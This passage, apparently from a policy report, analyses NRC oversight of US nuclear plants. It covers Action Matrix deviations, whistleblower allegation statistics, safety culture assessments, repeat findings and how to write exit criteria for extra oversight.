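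The decisions to lower oversight also bear on unfinished fixes. Browns Ferry, Perry and Monticello all ran into the rule, since abolished, that sent a plant to Column 4 when a serious problem stayed open for too long. Browns Ferry had told the NRC that it was ready for its inspection, but both the plant and the regional inspectors were too busy, so the deviation spared it from a delay that was at least partly the NRC's. (Staff had also misread the rule.)

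Perry had a weaker case for an exception. It had been in Column 3 since the second quarter of 2011 because of a White finding and a White indicator, both about protecting workers from radiation. In November 2012 it failed its supplemental inspection, and under the rules it should then have moved to Column 4. The executive director kept it in Column 3 because nothing recent suggested significant problems elsewhere in the plant. The Column 4 inspection covers the breadth of a plant's failings, so there was some reason not to use it on a narrow problem. But the rule was meant for firms that took too long to fix problems, as Perry had.

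### Monticello, 2015

The Monticello nuclear plant in Minnesota received a Yellow finding in 2013 for weaknesses in its flood plans and went into Column 3. NRC inspectors closed the finding in December 2014, after seven quarters. But in that same quarter, other inspectors identified a security problem that turned out to be worse than Green. The two findings met the condition for Column 4, according to the NRC's *Annual Assessment Letter for the Monticello Nuclear Generating Plant* (2015).

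The NRC issued the final rating of the security finding on 26 February 2015 and told the firm the next day that the executive director had approved a deviation. In a news release, the NRC (2015) announced that it would "deviate from its normal process and place Monticello in Column 2". The plant therefore avoided Column 4 and moved down a column.

This conflicts with the rule in the current chapter that only findings and indicators can change a plant's column. Under the May 2026 wording, the NRC could have reduced its actions, but Monticello would have stayed in Column 4 on the record. The public list also describes the Perry and Browns Ferry deviations as keeping a plant in its column. The older entries for Oconee and Waterford describe only the actions the NRC would take. For Monticello, the NRC openly explained in both the letter and the release that the normal rules led to Column 4.

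The reasons for leniency were fairly good. One recent inspection found that the firm had dealt with the flooding problem, and another found that it was generally getting better at identifying and resolving problems. Cynthia Pederson, the head of the region, argued that Column 4 plants tend to have problems across several areas, and that Monticello did not.

In the same assessment letter, however, the NRC kept open a warning about human performance. Too many findings at the plant still involved staff who had not chosen the cautious option, and the firm had not finished all the corrective actions it had proposed. In return for the lighter treatment, the plant's owner, Xcel Energy, agreed to an independent safety culture assessment focused on human performance, which Column 2 does not require. The deviation would stay open until the firm had completed the Column 2 actions and the NRC had reviewed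 the safety culture assessment. If the firm did not meet these conditions, or another finding worse than Green appeared in the meantime, the NRC would reconsider the plant's column.

So the deviation gave Monticello less oversight than Column 4 and somewhat more than Column 2. No column neatly fits a plant with a mixed record, and this level of oversight was arguably more suitable than either.

### Extra steps that need no deviation

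Regions can do much more than the matrix prescribes without going to the executive director. For example, they can widen a supplemental inspection when a firm has not taken the expected actions.

A region can also keep up extra oversight for up to two years after a plant leaves Column 4. Senior NRC managers may visit the site to review the firm's progress on its improvement plan and its repair backlog. They may also take part in the annual public meetings and sign off the letters that follow. Inspectors may carry out more of the Column 4 inspection or follow up on earlier commitments, for up to 200 hours in total. In 2005 the average plant received that much inspection in under three weeks. Staff must discuss their reasons at the annual review and describe the extra actions in the annual letter, and a headquarters branch chief must agree to the letter.

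This allowance grew out of the deviations for Cooper, Indian Point 2 and Davis-Besse. It originally lasted one year. It now also covers plants that leave the separate process for shut-down reactors.

The NRC follows a different route when a plant has a cross-cutting issue, its term for a recurring weakness in human performance, problem-solving or the freedom to raise concerns. It opens an issue about problem-solving after three consecutive twice-yearly reviews have found the same pattern. If the issue persists at the next review, the region may ask the firm for a written response, a meeting or a safety culture assessment. If the issue persists after that and the region has run out of these options, the region may consider actions that the matrix does not prescribe, such as having its head or the director of the headquarters reactor office meet the firm's board of directors.

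With two reviews a year, the region would reach that point about two years after it first recorded the pattern. The chapter does not call such a meeting a deviation, but it asks the region to consult the director of the reactor office and the executive director, who would also have to agree to a deviation.

The NRC uses a separate enforcement policy instead of the colour scheme when a firm breaks a rule deliberately, obstructs the agency's work or causes actual harm. Inspectors can follow up on these violations without a deviation. Staff also do not need a deviation to spend extra effort on questions unrelated to the firm's performance, but those questions are sometimes hard to identify. Part of the extra effort at Seabrook in 2012 went into writing technical guidance for NRC staff on degrading concrete, and it is unclear how much of that work would need a deviation today.

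Staff can also use discretion in the firm's favour. After consulting headquarters, a regional division director can leave an old design fault out of the matrix if the fault meets the conditions for exemption.

The deviation list covers only the decisions that the NRC chose to refer to its highest level, so it understates how often NRC staff go beyond the scale or do less than it prescribes.

### Taking a plant off the scale

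Beyond extra inspections and meetings there is the separate process for shut-down reactors, which has its own manual chapter, number 0350. The NRC considers a plant for it when four conditions hold:

- The plant is in Column 4 or 5, or has had a significant operational event.
- It has shut down, or its owner has committed to shutting it down, to deal with the performance problems.
- A regulatory hold, such as an NRC order, is in effect.
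- NRC managers decide to use the process.

A plant can meet the first condition and still stay on the normal scale. In one of the NRC's hypothetical cases, Plant A is in Column 4 but keeps running. It gets the heavy inspection and a confirmatory action letter, but chapter 0350 does not apply.

Once a plant is in the process, the owner prepares an improvement and restart plan, and the NRC inspects the plant against a restart checklist. A panel oversees the work and holds public meetings. Every quarter, NRC managers review whether the plant belongs in Column 5. When the owner has met the restart conditions, the head of the region issues a letter authorising restart, though the commissioners or the executive director may have to approve it if the NRC has issued orders. The panel decides how long to stay involved and when normal assessment resumes.

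Davis-Besse spent about three years in this process after the discovery of the cavity in its reactor vessel head. The plant was already shut down when it entered the process, and the NRC never put it in Column 5. According to the GAO, no other plant entered Column 5 between 2001 and 2005.

The NRC gives three examples of grounds for Column 5 and the shutdown order that comes with it. The first is several serious violations of the licence, regulations or orders. The second is a loss of confidence that the firm can run the plant as designed, for reasons that may include the demonstrated lack of an effective corrective action programme. The third is a pattern of failing to resolve earlier significant concerns. A firm's failure to fix known problems can therefore contribute to a shutdown under the second or third ground.

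The NRC expects a plant to pass through Column 4 and its inspection before a shutdown order, but does not require it. In principle, a firm in a low column could be ordered to shut down because it repeatedly failed to fix problems. In practice, that would be a very large step for a plant with nothing worse than White findings, which now stays in Column 2, and it is unclear whether those findings would count as significant concerns. Ayres and Braithwaite's warning about agencies that have only drastic sanctions applies here. For this kind of plant, a deviation from the scale is the main formal step between a light inspection and closure, and the NRC may need it more often now that the scale responds to fewer problems.

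### Is this power arbitrary?

The history of the watch list gives some reason to distrust a power like this. A firm with only Green findings can face months of extra inspections because senior officials are uneasy about it, while another firm with the same record faces none.

The procedure addresses the old complaint that regions acted inconsistently. A region cannot approve its own deviation, and two senior officials at headquarters see requests from every region. The reasons are also public in most cases, so a critic can read the memo, dispute it, and judge, for example, that the case for Perry was weaker than the case for Browns Ferry. However, the Oconee memo is private, and the NRC has not published the details of Monticello's security finding.

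The regulator has also used this power sparingly, making ten new decisions to raise oversight in about 13 years, in an industry that had 103 reactors at 65 sites in 2006. The review after each deviation can turn a one-off judgement into a rule for all plants, as it did for plants leaving Column 4. Turning judgements into rules is probably the best answer to the charge that these decisions are arbitrary, though it has worked better for recovering plants than for weak safety cultures.

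The safeguards are less useful to a firm that wants to know in advance how it will be treated. The phrase "rare instances" describes how often the NRC should deviate but gives almost no guidance on when. The firm has no formal say beforehand, and everyone who has to approve the decision works for the NRC. In practice, some firms have been able to negotiate, including Xcel Energy and the owner of Peach Bottom. Because the memo need not include exit criteria, a deviation can last for years, as Indian Point's did through repeated renewals.

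A firm that gets extra inspections will object if the reasons are poor, but a firm that gets fewer than the scale sets has no reason to complain. People who live near the plant might complain, but they learn of the decision only after it has taken effect.

The largest gap is that the NRC has to explain a deviation but not a decision against one. According to the GAO, between 13 and 30 plants had an open cross-cutting issue in each year from 2001 to 2005. Over the same period, the NRC approved a deviation because of the work environment only at Salem and Hope Creek. Routine follow-up may well have been enough for most of the other plants, but nobody outside the agency can check whether similar plants got similar treatment, because the public list includes reasons only for the plants where the NRC acted. Regions could fill much of this gap by recording once a year which plants with persistent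 problems they had considered for a deviation and why they decided against one.

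## Reading the warning signs: allegations, self-assessments and repeat findings

A regional office needs evidence beyond the findings and indicators that decide a plant's column to justify doing more than that column prescribes. Regional managers review much of this evidence once a year, spending between 20 minutes and an hour on each plant. Under NRC procedure, they hear from the resident inspectors, allegation staff and several headquarters offices. Most of the signs they discuss, such as a rise in allegations, a poor culture survey or a backlog of overdue repairs, are indirect. These signs can appear at a sound plant and may all be absent at one in serious trouble.

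### Davis-Besse, 2002

The Davis-Besse plant had good ratings until March 2002, when a cavity was discovered in its reactor vessel head. Coolant had leaked through cracked nozzles and left boric acid on top of the vessel, and the acid had eaten through the steel down to a thin inner liner. For years, staff had cleaned up acid deposits and replaced filters clogged with rust without tracing either to its source.

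The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body that reviews its members' plants, concluded that the organisation had moved "from implementing high standards to justifying minimum standards". INPO blamed short-term production goals, weak management oversight and a habit of treating symptoms, in a diagnosis quoted in the Utilities Service Alliance's *Salem / Hope Creek Safety Culture Assessment* (2004). It then required nuclear utilities to assess their own safety culture, and in particular whether they were putting production ahead of safety.

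Since December 2004, the NRC has also required its managers to consider the conclusions of outside reviewers, such as INPO and the International Atomic Energy Agency, in their annual review. The NRC does this to check its own inspections and assessments, so a bad INPO review of a plant that the NRC rates highly should make managers ask what their inspectors missed. But the NRC keeps INPO's conclusions out of its letters to plants, and the public cannot see when the two disagree.

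The larger changes of 2006 came late because, according to the GAO, the agency had regarded safety culture as a matter for plant management.

The signs are easy to pick out once you know about the cavity. But clogged filters and acid deposits also occur at plants with nothing seriously wrong, so a regulator has to know how often a sign appears both with and without the problem.

### What the allegation figures count

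In 2024 the NRC received 261 allegations about reactors, other users of nuclear material and their suppliers, down from 268 the year before, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024. These totals include allegations from members of the public and from the firms themselves, so they are not a count of whistleblowers. One allegation typically contains one to three separate concerns. Firms submitted 48 percent of the 2024 concerns about wrongdoing, usually to report that they were investigating their own staff or managers.

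The NRC's next step depends on the type of concern. It may send inspectors to look into a technical problem, or pass the problem to the firm and ask for a response. Its Office of Investigations handles suspected deliberate violations.

A worker who claims retaliation, which the NRC calls discrimination, must first provide facts suggesting that the worker did something the law protects, such as raising a safety concern; that the employer then took action against the worker; that those responsible knew about the protected activity; and that it was at least part of their reason. In 2024, 41 percent of retaliation concerns at reactors passed this test. The NRC then offers mediation as an alternative to an investigation. It made 18 offers that year, and eight led to an agreement to mediate. If the two sides settle, the NRC does not investigate, so nobody establishes whether the retaliation happened.

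From 2020 to 2024, the NRC substantiated about 22 percent of the concerns about reactors, ranging from 18 percent in 2024 to 26 percent in 2023. The rest were not necessarily false. For example, one worker at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois anonymously reported a climate of fear but gave too little detail for the NRC to evaluate the claim. Of the 2024 retaliation cases that passed the four-part test and had closed by April 2025, 83 percent closed because the worker withdrew.

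Substantiated allegations rarely lead to formal action. The site totals in the NRC's *Reactor Allegations Substantiated by CY Received* (2026) add up to 128 allegations at operating reactors, received since January 2022, in which the agency confirmed at least one concern. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations Substantiated with Regulatory Response* (2026) lists only three that led to a violation, finding, order or similar step, one each at Columbia, Hatch and Quad Cities. The firm may already have fixed many of the others, but a regulator that looked only at its enforcement record would miss nearly all the problems that workers had correctly reported.

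### How the NRC singles out sites

For its annual report, the NRC looks for sites with unusually many allegations from "onsite sources", meaning current and former employees, contractors, and anonymous callers, who it assumes work at the site. People who go to the regulator instead of their own managers may not trust those managers, so the NRC treats a large number of these allegations as a possible sign of a poor work environment.

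Big sites generate more allegations, so the NRC compares each site with the median for the year and sets a higher threshold for larger sites.

| Size of site | Bar for closer review | Onsite allegations needed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| One reactor, or fewer than 800 people | More than 2.25 times the median | 7 |
| Two reactors, or 800 to 1,000 people | More than 3 times the median | 10 |
| Three reactors, or more than 1,000 people | More than 4.5 times the median | 14 |

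The median in 2024 was three onsite allegations per site, and two sites exceeded the threshold: Saint Lucie in Florida, with 20, and Quad Cities, with 11.

The result depends heavily on how the NRC calculates the median. Its report lists 56 operating sites, nine of which had no onsite allegations in 2024. The median is two for all 56 sites but three for the other 47, so the NRC seems to have excluded the sites with no allegations. With a median of two, the threshold would have fallen to five allegations for a one-reactor site and seven for a two-reactor site. Sequoyah (eight allegations), Harris (six), Columbia and Davis-Besse (five each) would then all have qualified for closer review.

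The rule also only compares sites with each other, so if allegations doubled everywhere, the median would double too and the NRC would single out the same sites as before. The NRC has no rule for sites with suspiciously few allegations, although frightened workers may make none at all.

The number of people at a site can change faster than the size bands allow for. The two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia had 24 onsite allegations in 2020, 38 in 2021 and 28 in 2022, when thousands of people were building them, but only five in 2023. The NRC says it considers such changes when it applies the rule.

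### How often chance produces a surge

Allegation numbers are small, so they jump around even when nothing has changed. Suppose workers at a site make an average of five allegations a year, independently of one another and at a constant rate. The number in any one year then follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of exactly *k* allegations is

P(*k*) = e⁻⁵ × 5ᵏ / *k*!

This gives a probability of 0.0082 for 11 allegations, 0.0034 for 12 and 0.0013 for 13. Adding these to the probabilities for all higher counts gives about 0.014 for 11 or more. A regulator watching 50 such sites should therefore expect about 0.7 of them (50 × 0.014) to reach 11 each year by chance alone, and at least one site would do so in about half of all years.

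Chance doesn't explain the number of allegations at the two sites the NRC picked out in 2024. Saint Lucie had averaged 3.5 onsite allegations a year over the previous four years. If that was still its true rate, the probability of 20 or more in a year would be about one in a billion. Quad Cities had averaged 1.75, and at that rate the probability of 11 or more would be about one in 400,000.

These tiny probabilities are correct only if allegations are independent, and often they are not. A dispute over one manager can lead the same crew to file half a dozen complaints. Such clustering makes large surges much more common than the formula predicts. The regulator can look for it by checking whether the allegations come from one department or concern one event. Even when a surge is certainly real, the regulator can conclude from it only that something changed.

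### What a rise can mean

More allegations may mean the plant is becoming less safe and workers are noticing. Or the plant may be no worse than before, but staff have stopped trusting the firm's own channels and take their concerns to the regulator instead. Staff may also have become more willing to speak up in general, which is what a regulator wants.

Other data can help to separate these explanations. The table shows what one would roughly expect to see in each case.

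| Evidence | Plant becoming less safe | Staff distrust internal channels | Staff readier to speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns raised inside the firm | Rise | Fall | Rise |
| Share of allegations that are anonymous | Little change | Rises | Falls |
| Retaliation claims | Little change | Rise | Little change |
| Share substantiated | Steady or rising | Could go either way | May fall, as people report smaller matters |

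Apart from their own boss, the main place for workers at a US nuclear plant to raise concerns internally is the employee concerns programme, which takes complaints confidentially. When reviewing allegations, NRC staff should look for signs that workers are losing confidence in the programme and report those signs to the team that inspects how the plant solves its problems.

At Saint Lucie, the most common subjects were a chilling effect (ten concerns), retaliation (six) and the corrective action programme (five). "Chilling effect" is the NRC's term for a perception that the firm discourages people from raising concerns. An NRC assessor led interviews with about 75 people in the operations department. The team concluded that senior managers' behaviour had created what the agency calls a chilled work environment, and that most operators would not take a nuclear safety concern to their own managers.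 In a separate inspection of other departments, staff felt free to raise concerns, but most of those interviewed hesitated to use the employee concerns programme. By May 2026 the NRC had substantiated at least one concern in seven of the allegations from 2024.

Distrust of internal channels is the explanation that best fits Saint Lucie, but some of the evidence doesn't support it. Only 4 percent of the onsite allegations were anonymous, and the firm's own programme had also received more concerns from operations. None of the six retaliation concerns were substantiated, and two of the workers decided not to pursue theirs. The NRC's *Reactor Discrimination Allegations by CY Received* (2026), which covers only claims that pass the four-part test, does not list Saint Lucie but shows five claims for Sequoyah in 2024. A regulator relying on retaliation claims would have gone to Sequoyah and missed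 the control-room staff at Saint Lucie who were reluctant to raise concerns.

Quad Cities had a different pattern. By May 2026 the NRC had substantiated none of the allegations it received about the plant in 2024. The firm's employee concerns programme had received more nuclear safety concerns than in the previous year, which would be surprising if staff had lost trust in it. Inspectors spoke to 179 people, individually or in groups, and judged the work environment adequate. They also found that the firm had dealt with the problems raised by the NRC's special inspection of the work environment in August 2023. Staff may have become more willing to speak up after that, which would fit the timing, but the figures can't prove it.

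The share of allegations substantiated is probably the most useful of these extra figures, because it measures how often the people complaining are right. In 2023 the River Bend plant in Louisiana had ten allegations, one fewer than Quad Cities had in 2024, and the NRC substantiated eight of them. But the figure arrives late, because an investigation can take up to a year. Five allegations about the Palisades plant in Michigan were still open in June 2026, according to the NRC's *Reactor Open Allegations by CY Received* (2026).

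Allegation counts also don't closely match Action Matrix ratings. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations from Onsite Sources by CY Received* (2026) shows Columbia and Palisades with eight each in 2025, the most of any operating site. Neither was among the five reactors that the NRC placed in its second performance category for that year, according to the trade news service NucNet; all the others were in the top category. The allegations could have been about minor matters, or they could have been early warnings. It would take several years of later ratings to tell.

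Outsiders can do some of this analysis because the NRC (2025) posts six sets of allegation counts by site and updates them monthly. But outsiders can't see how many people used the employee concerns programme. The firm has that number, and the NRC may learn it by asking.

By 2025, onsite allegations had fallen to two at Saint Lucie and three at Quad Cities. A fall is as hard to interpret as a rise, because people also stop complaining when they give up. At Saint Lucie, follow-up inspections gave the NRC some reassurance that the count alone would not have provided.

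### Internal, independent and third-party reviews

The results of a self-assessment depend on how able and willing the reviewers are to find problems. In an ordinary internal review, a department's managers examine its work. They know the work in detail and can repeat the review often, but they are judging work they are responsible for.

The NRC calls a safety culture assessment independent if the reviewers have no direct authority over the areas they examine and have not been responsible for them. Reviewers from head office or another plant have less to lose from a bad result than local managers do, but they work for the same company and may have picked up the same habits.

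In a third-party assessment, nobody on the team may belong to the firm or the plant's operator, though the firm's employees can act as liaisons and provide support. This type of assessment gives the strongest protection against a firm rating itself too favorably, but the firm usually still chooses and pays the assessors, and outsiders who stay for a week depend on what people tell them.

Only plants in Column 4 need a third-party culture assessment. If the region requests an assessment because of a persistent cross-cutting issue, it typically wants an independent one. If the issue concerns the work environment, the region can wait for one more assessment letter before asking, because such problems take longer to correct. It can also drop the request if the firm is making reasonable progress.

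Before relying on an assessment's result, the regulator has to establish that the method would have found a problem if one existed. It makes sense to check the reviewers first (their training, experience and distance from the people they are reviewing), then the scope, then whom they spoke to and how they chose them, and finally the conclusions. Part of the test for scope is whether the assessment covers all the safety culture attributes in the NRC's published list, as the agency's definition requires. If inspectors read the conclusions first, they will be tempted to accept a weak method that gives the answer they expected.

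Saint Lucie shows how much a review's findings depend on whom the reviewers interview. In the inspection that found staff comfortable raising concerns, the NRC team interviewed 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection, about three from each department. If a third of a department were afraid to speak up, a random sample of three would miss all of them about 30 percent of the time, even if everybody answered honestly. The finding may have been correct for those 12 people, but the interviews did not cover operations, where the trouble was.

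The most direct way to check an assessment is to repeat part of it. Independent assessors reviewed Saint Lucie's safety culture in November 2024 and February 2025. NRC inspectors then examined the results and, in March, interviewed 29 people themselves, most of them from operations. They found no new problems. If they had found that the old fear was still widespread, they would have had reason to distrust the assessors' methods as well as the firm.

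The NRC also has an inspection procedure, number 40100, to confirm that a firm is dealing with the weaknesses identified in its culture assessment. This is useful, but it is different from checking whether the assessment was complete, since a firm can fix every weakness listed and still have a more serious problem that the assessment missed.

When a firm rates itself more favourably than inspectors do, the inspectors should find out why before judging the firm's honesty. Sometimes the two have heard from different people. At Saint Lucie, the firm's employee concerns programme received no retaliation concerns in the period when the NRC received six, most likely because workers who feared their employer didn't report their concerns to an office the employer ran. The firm may therefore have had no way to see the problem, which is itself a weakness in its oversight.

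If a firm keeps rating itself well where inspectors keep finding faults, the regulator should give less weight to everything else the firm reports about itself, including its claims to have finished corrective actions. A firm deserves more trust if it judges itself more harshly than the inspectors do. But a firm that gets extra inspections for every candid self-assessment will soon stop writing them.

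### Do culture surveys track safety?

Many self-assessments include a staff survey. In a 2014 paper in the journal *Safety Science*, Stephanie Morrow, Kenneth Koves and Valerie Barnes tested whether survey answers are related to how safely a plant runs. They compared the answers of 2,876 people at 63 US nuclear sites with other measures of the sites' safety performance. Sites with better survey scores tended to do better on those measures in the same period. The evidence that a survey could predict later performance was weaker.

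This is decent support for a general link, since the sample covered nearly the whole industry. But 2,876 people at 63 sites is only about 46 per site, and a site may employ 800 or more, so any one site's score is imprecise. With 63 sites, a correlation as small as 0.25 passes the usual test of statistical significance, yet it would account for only about 6 percent of the variation between sites. Such a correlation could be real and interesting to a researcher but of almost no use for deciding which plant to inspect next.

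The direction of cause is also unclear. A poor culture may lead to equipment failures and unplanned shutdowns, but staff who have just been through a bad year will also give more negative answers. Data on later years help to separate the two explanations, but that evidence is more limited, as it was in the NRC's 2014 review of its formal warnings.

Surveys are easier to defend as a way of finding differences within a site. If one department scores far below the others, or far below its own score two years ago, inspectors know where to start asking questions. A site-wide average would have hidden the operators at Saint Lucie among everyone else. Managers can also coach or press staff to give good answers, particularly if they know the regulator will use the score. Interviews are harder to manipulate across a whole department, but they take far more time and their results depend on the interviewer.

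### Repeat findings

When NRC inspectors record a finding, they consider whether a broader weakness contributed to it. If enough findings share the same kind of weakness, the site has what the NRC calls a cross-cutting theme. A theme that appears at three reviews in a row normally becomes a cross-cutting issue. The NRC counts findings over two overlapping 12-month periods, January to December and July to June, and combines the findings from all the reactors at a site.

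Under the NRC's May 2026 rules, the threshold for a theme in one of these periods is 20 findings linked to human performance, or 12 linked to problem identification and resolution (how well the plant finds and fixes its faults).

The threshold of 12 findings is high. The GAO's count of findings of all kinds from 2001 to 2005 works out to about 12 per site per year, so to reach the threshold today, a site would need as many findings about problem-solving alone as the average site then had in total. Inspectors also have less time to find problems since the 2026 cuts to inspection. The rule will produce few false alarms, but a plant could have a seriously weak corrective action programme and stay below 12 for years.

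The same revision made the count less specific, because the NRC now classifies findings only by broad area when it looks for themes. Twelve findings could all stem from repairs that the firm kept postponing, or from a mixture of late repairs, poor diagnosis and unlogged faults. A pattern with one cause is much better evidence of a broken programme, so a regulator using such a count also has to read the findings.

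The number of findings also depends on inspection effort. If inspectors spend an extra 200 hours at a plant, they will probably record more findings there, and the plant will seem to have deteriorated. Findings per 1,000 inspection hours would be a fairer measure, although inspectors at a troubled plant also look where they are more likely to find problems.

The NRC can respond more flexibly to warning signs that fall below its formal thresholds. Since October 2024, staff may identify a potential safety culture concern if findings in similar areas have increased for more than one quarter, or if the resident inspectors are worried. Managers should then consider telling the firm informally, so that it can act before the problem grows. At the annual review, staff also check two years of findings for clusters in areas such as engineering and corrective action, and can use an unusually high number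 to choose what to inspect next. These responses probably suit a weak signal better than a formal warning does, since a false alarm leads to little more than a conversation or a different inspection sample.

### The work environment and chilling effect letters

For the work environment, the NRC doesn't wait for a dozen findings. It looks back over 18 months, and any one of these is enough for a theme:

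- Inspectors have linked a finding to the work environment, and more than one person was affected.
- The site has received a chilling effect letter, or an earlier one is still open.
- The NRC has taken enforcement action over retaliation at one of its three more serious levels, or has issued a confirmatory order involving retaliation.

The region can remove the theme if it concludes the firm has dealt with the concern. Otherwise it should open an issue at the fourth consecutive review, one review later than for the other two areas. It can hold off if the firm has made enough progress.

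The NRC typically sends a chilling effect letter when it concludes that a work environment is chilled and the firm needs to correct it. The letter is meant to ensure that the firm is doing enough for people to raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

The NRC issued no chilling effect letters in 2024, although it confirmed a chilled environment in Saint Lucie's operations department that year. It followed up with inspections instead, which may have been the better choice if the firm was already acting. The second of these triggers therefore depends on the NRC's own decisions as well as on conditions at the plant, and anyone using the letters to count US plants with frightened staff in 2024 would have missed Saint Lucie.

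The retaliation trigger has a similar weakness. Workers withdraw their claims, and a settlement in mediation stops the investigation, so a site could have several credible complaints without any enforcement action. A regulator should therefore look at credible claims as they come in, not only at the cases it eventually wins.

### Overdue fixes and problems that come back

The size of a repair backlog, which firms and inspectors often quote, is hard to interpret without knowing how many problems the plant logs each year. For example, two plants might each have 300 open corrective actions, but the first logs 1,200 problems a year and the second logs 200. If each plant closes actions about as fast as it opens them, the average time an action stays open is the backlog divided by the number logged per year, which is three months at the first plant and 18 months at the second.

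The second plant looks no worse on a chart of open items, and would look better on a chart of problems found. Its staff may be reporting less because the plant has fewer faults, or because they have learned that reporting is pointless. At Salem and Hope Creek, some staff told the Utilities Service Alliance team in 2004 that they were reluctant to log problems because they would probably have to do the extra work themselves.

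The average age of open items hides the oldest ones, which matter most. A plant can close hundreds of trivial actions in a few weeks and bring its average down while three difficult safety repairs wait another year. A regulator should therefore ask for the age of the oldest items by safety significance, and how many times the firm has moved each due date. Some delays are justified, such as when a repair has to wait for the next refuelling shutdown, but a delay is harder to excuse once the repair has missed two of those shutdowns.

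Pressure to reduce the backlog can make the data less reliable. If managers are judged on meeting due dates, staff have a reason to close actions that have not solved the problem. The regulator then sees fewer overdue items and more recurring faults. For example, quality assurance staff at the Salem and Hope Creek site found that the plant had not adequately carried out 20 of 33 supposedly completed corrective actions on controlling the reactor.

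A fault that returns after the firm has closed the corrective action is a stronger sign than an overdue repair that the firm isn't fixing its problems, because the firm can no longer say that it just needs more time. Either the diagnosis was wrong, the fix was inadequate, or nobody carried it out. To use recurrence as a warning sign, inspectors have to group faults by cause. Three different valves failing because nobody trained the maintenance crew is one unfixed problem, while the same pump failing twice for unrelated reasons is bad luck or old age. Inspectors also have to allow enough time for a fault to recur. They can't tell much about whether a repair to a backup generator worked until the generator has run a few times.

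Inspectors can judge whether a plant's completed fixes are adequate by rechecking a random sample of them. If one in five were inadequate, a sample of ten would include at least one inadequate fix about 89 percent of the time. The sample also has to be recent. The NRC's team inspections of problem-solving are now three years apart, so managers at an annual review may be judging a plant's repairs on a report more than two years old.

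## How to write exit criteria and step down

When a regulator steps up oversight of a firm for not finishing its fixes, it has to specify what would count as finished. If it leaves this vague, the firm doesn't know what to work on. Officials may then end the extra oversight because they are tired of it, or continue it because nobody wants to approve ending it.

### Five kinds of exit criterion

| Criterion | Example | What it shows | How a firm can meet it without becoming safer |
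|---|---|---|---|
| Actions completed | The firm trains all staff to recognise risk | The firm did what it promised | Staff attend the course and work as before |
| Inspection passed | Inspectors accept the repairs to a set of valves | The work was adequate where the inspectors looked | The firm prepares the areas it expects them to visit |
| Outcomes sustained | No repeat of a fault for a year | Failures are rarer, for whatever reason | It is lucky, or staff report less |
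| Time elapsed | Two years under extra inspections | The regulator has watched for two years | It waits |
| Outside verification | A third party assesses the safety culture | People with less at stake agree that things are better | It hires a lenient assessor or narrows the scope |

Relying on one kind of exit criterion makes a premature release more likely. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in 2007, where some guards had not been paying attention, the operator's commitments lasted until the NRC had reviewed its root cause analysis, its corrective actions and schedule, and its method for judging whether the actions worked. The NRC could have released the operator for having a good plan, before anyone knew whether the guards had become more alert.

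Suppose a firm has to fix a pump that leaks whenever it runs hot. Fitting a new seal completes the required action, but the leak will return if the seal wasn't the cause. An inspector can check the diagnosis and the workmanship, but it takes months of hot running to show whether the leak has gone. An outside engineer can check that the firm hasn't left bad runs out of the test logs. The passage of time alone doesn't show that the repair worked, but the other evidence takes time to collect.

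Each added exit criterion gives a firm that has recovered another chance to fail through bad luck. If such a firm has a 90 percent chance of meeting each of five independent criteria, it has only a 59 percent chance of meeting all five on the first attempt. A regulator should therefore add a criterion only if it covers something the others miss.

### How a plant leaves Column 4

The NRC combines several kinds of exit criteria for plants in Column 4. After the 95003 inspection, the regional office sends the firm a confirmatory action letter, which records the commitments in the firm's improvement plan and any other written or spoken commitments. The NRC tells its regional offices to identify the actions that will justify an exit once the firm has carried them out effectively and inspectors have validated them. These actions should be "as clear and objective as possible".

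Inspectors can close the original findings when the plant passes the 95003 inspection, but the plant stays in Column 4 until they have also checked and accepted what the letter requires. It may therefore spend some time in Column 4 with no open findings or indicators. This is the scale's strictest rule on unfinished fixes. A plant can move down from Column 2 or 3 once inspectors accept its analysis and plan, even if some repairs remain, but to leave Column 4 the firm must do the work and show that it was effective. The plant then moves to the column that matches its remaining inputs, which may be Column 1.

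The manual also lists six signs that performance has really improved, which the region should consider:

- New events and findings do not reveal similar serious weaknesses.
- Findings and indicators do not point to similar weaknesses that the firm has yet to deal with.
- The firm's improvement programme has produced sustained improvement.
- Supplemental inspections show progress in the main areas of weakness.
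- Nothing has led the NRC to go beyond the actions listed for Column 4.
- The firm has made significant progress on any orders or formal demands for information.

None of the six signs has a number or time period attached. The manual's only guidance on timing is that real improvements typically take longer than several quarters. "Sustained improvement" mostly restates what the region is trying to find out, and the first two signs depend on how thoroughly inspectors look, which matters more after the 2026 cuts. The list is a reasonable checklist for an official deciding whether to sign, but a firm could not plan its recovery around it, so the letter has to be specific.

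After the exit, the region may choose to taper its extra attention over two years. The extra inspections are limited to 200 hours in total, an average of less than two hours a week. Managers' site visits and public meetings don't count towards the limit, but inspectors can still check only a small sample of the firm's work. If the plant relapses, it returns to Column 4 only when new findings or indicators meet the usual conditions.

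### Is "increased confidence" a criterion?

The NRC has looser rules for closing a cross-cutting issue, such as a recurring weakness in problem-solving. The regional office chooses the closing criteria, and should describe them clearly in its assessment letter and confirm the result with a follow-up inspection. The NRC gives three examples of criteria: fewer findings of the same kind than when the issue opened, an improving trend in the latest half of the assessment period, and "increased confidence" in the firm's ability to deal with the issue. Under the third, the office closes the issue even if the plant still has enough findings to count as having the problem.

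Requiring fewer findings is a weak exit test because the NRC opens issues after bad years, and the count usually falls afterward even if the plant hasn't improved. Suppose a plant's true average is 12 problem-solving findings a year, and the NRC opens an issue after a year with 14. If nothing changes, a later year will still have 13 or fewer about 68 percent of the time.

"Increased confidence" describes the inspectors' state of mind, so a firm can't tell from it what to do next, and an outsider can't check whether the firm has done it. It does let inspectors take account of improvements that the 12-month count doesn't yet reflect. A firm that fixed its problems in March will still have January's findings against it in December, when a sensible inspector may know that the count is out of date. But the inspector must know this from some evidence, such as a set of well-diagnosed faults or a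 sample of repairs that held. The region could make that evidence the criterion for closing the issue, and record what would make it lose confidence again.

When a plant leaves Column 4, the region also has grounds to close any cross-cutting issues the plant still has. This avoids inspecting the same work twice, but if the confirmatory action letter leaves out a weakness, the plant may lose both kinds of extra attention at once.

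### Arkansas Nuclear One, 2013 to 2018

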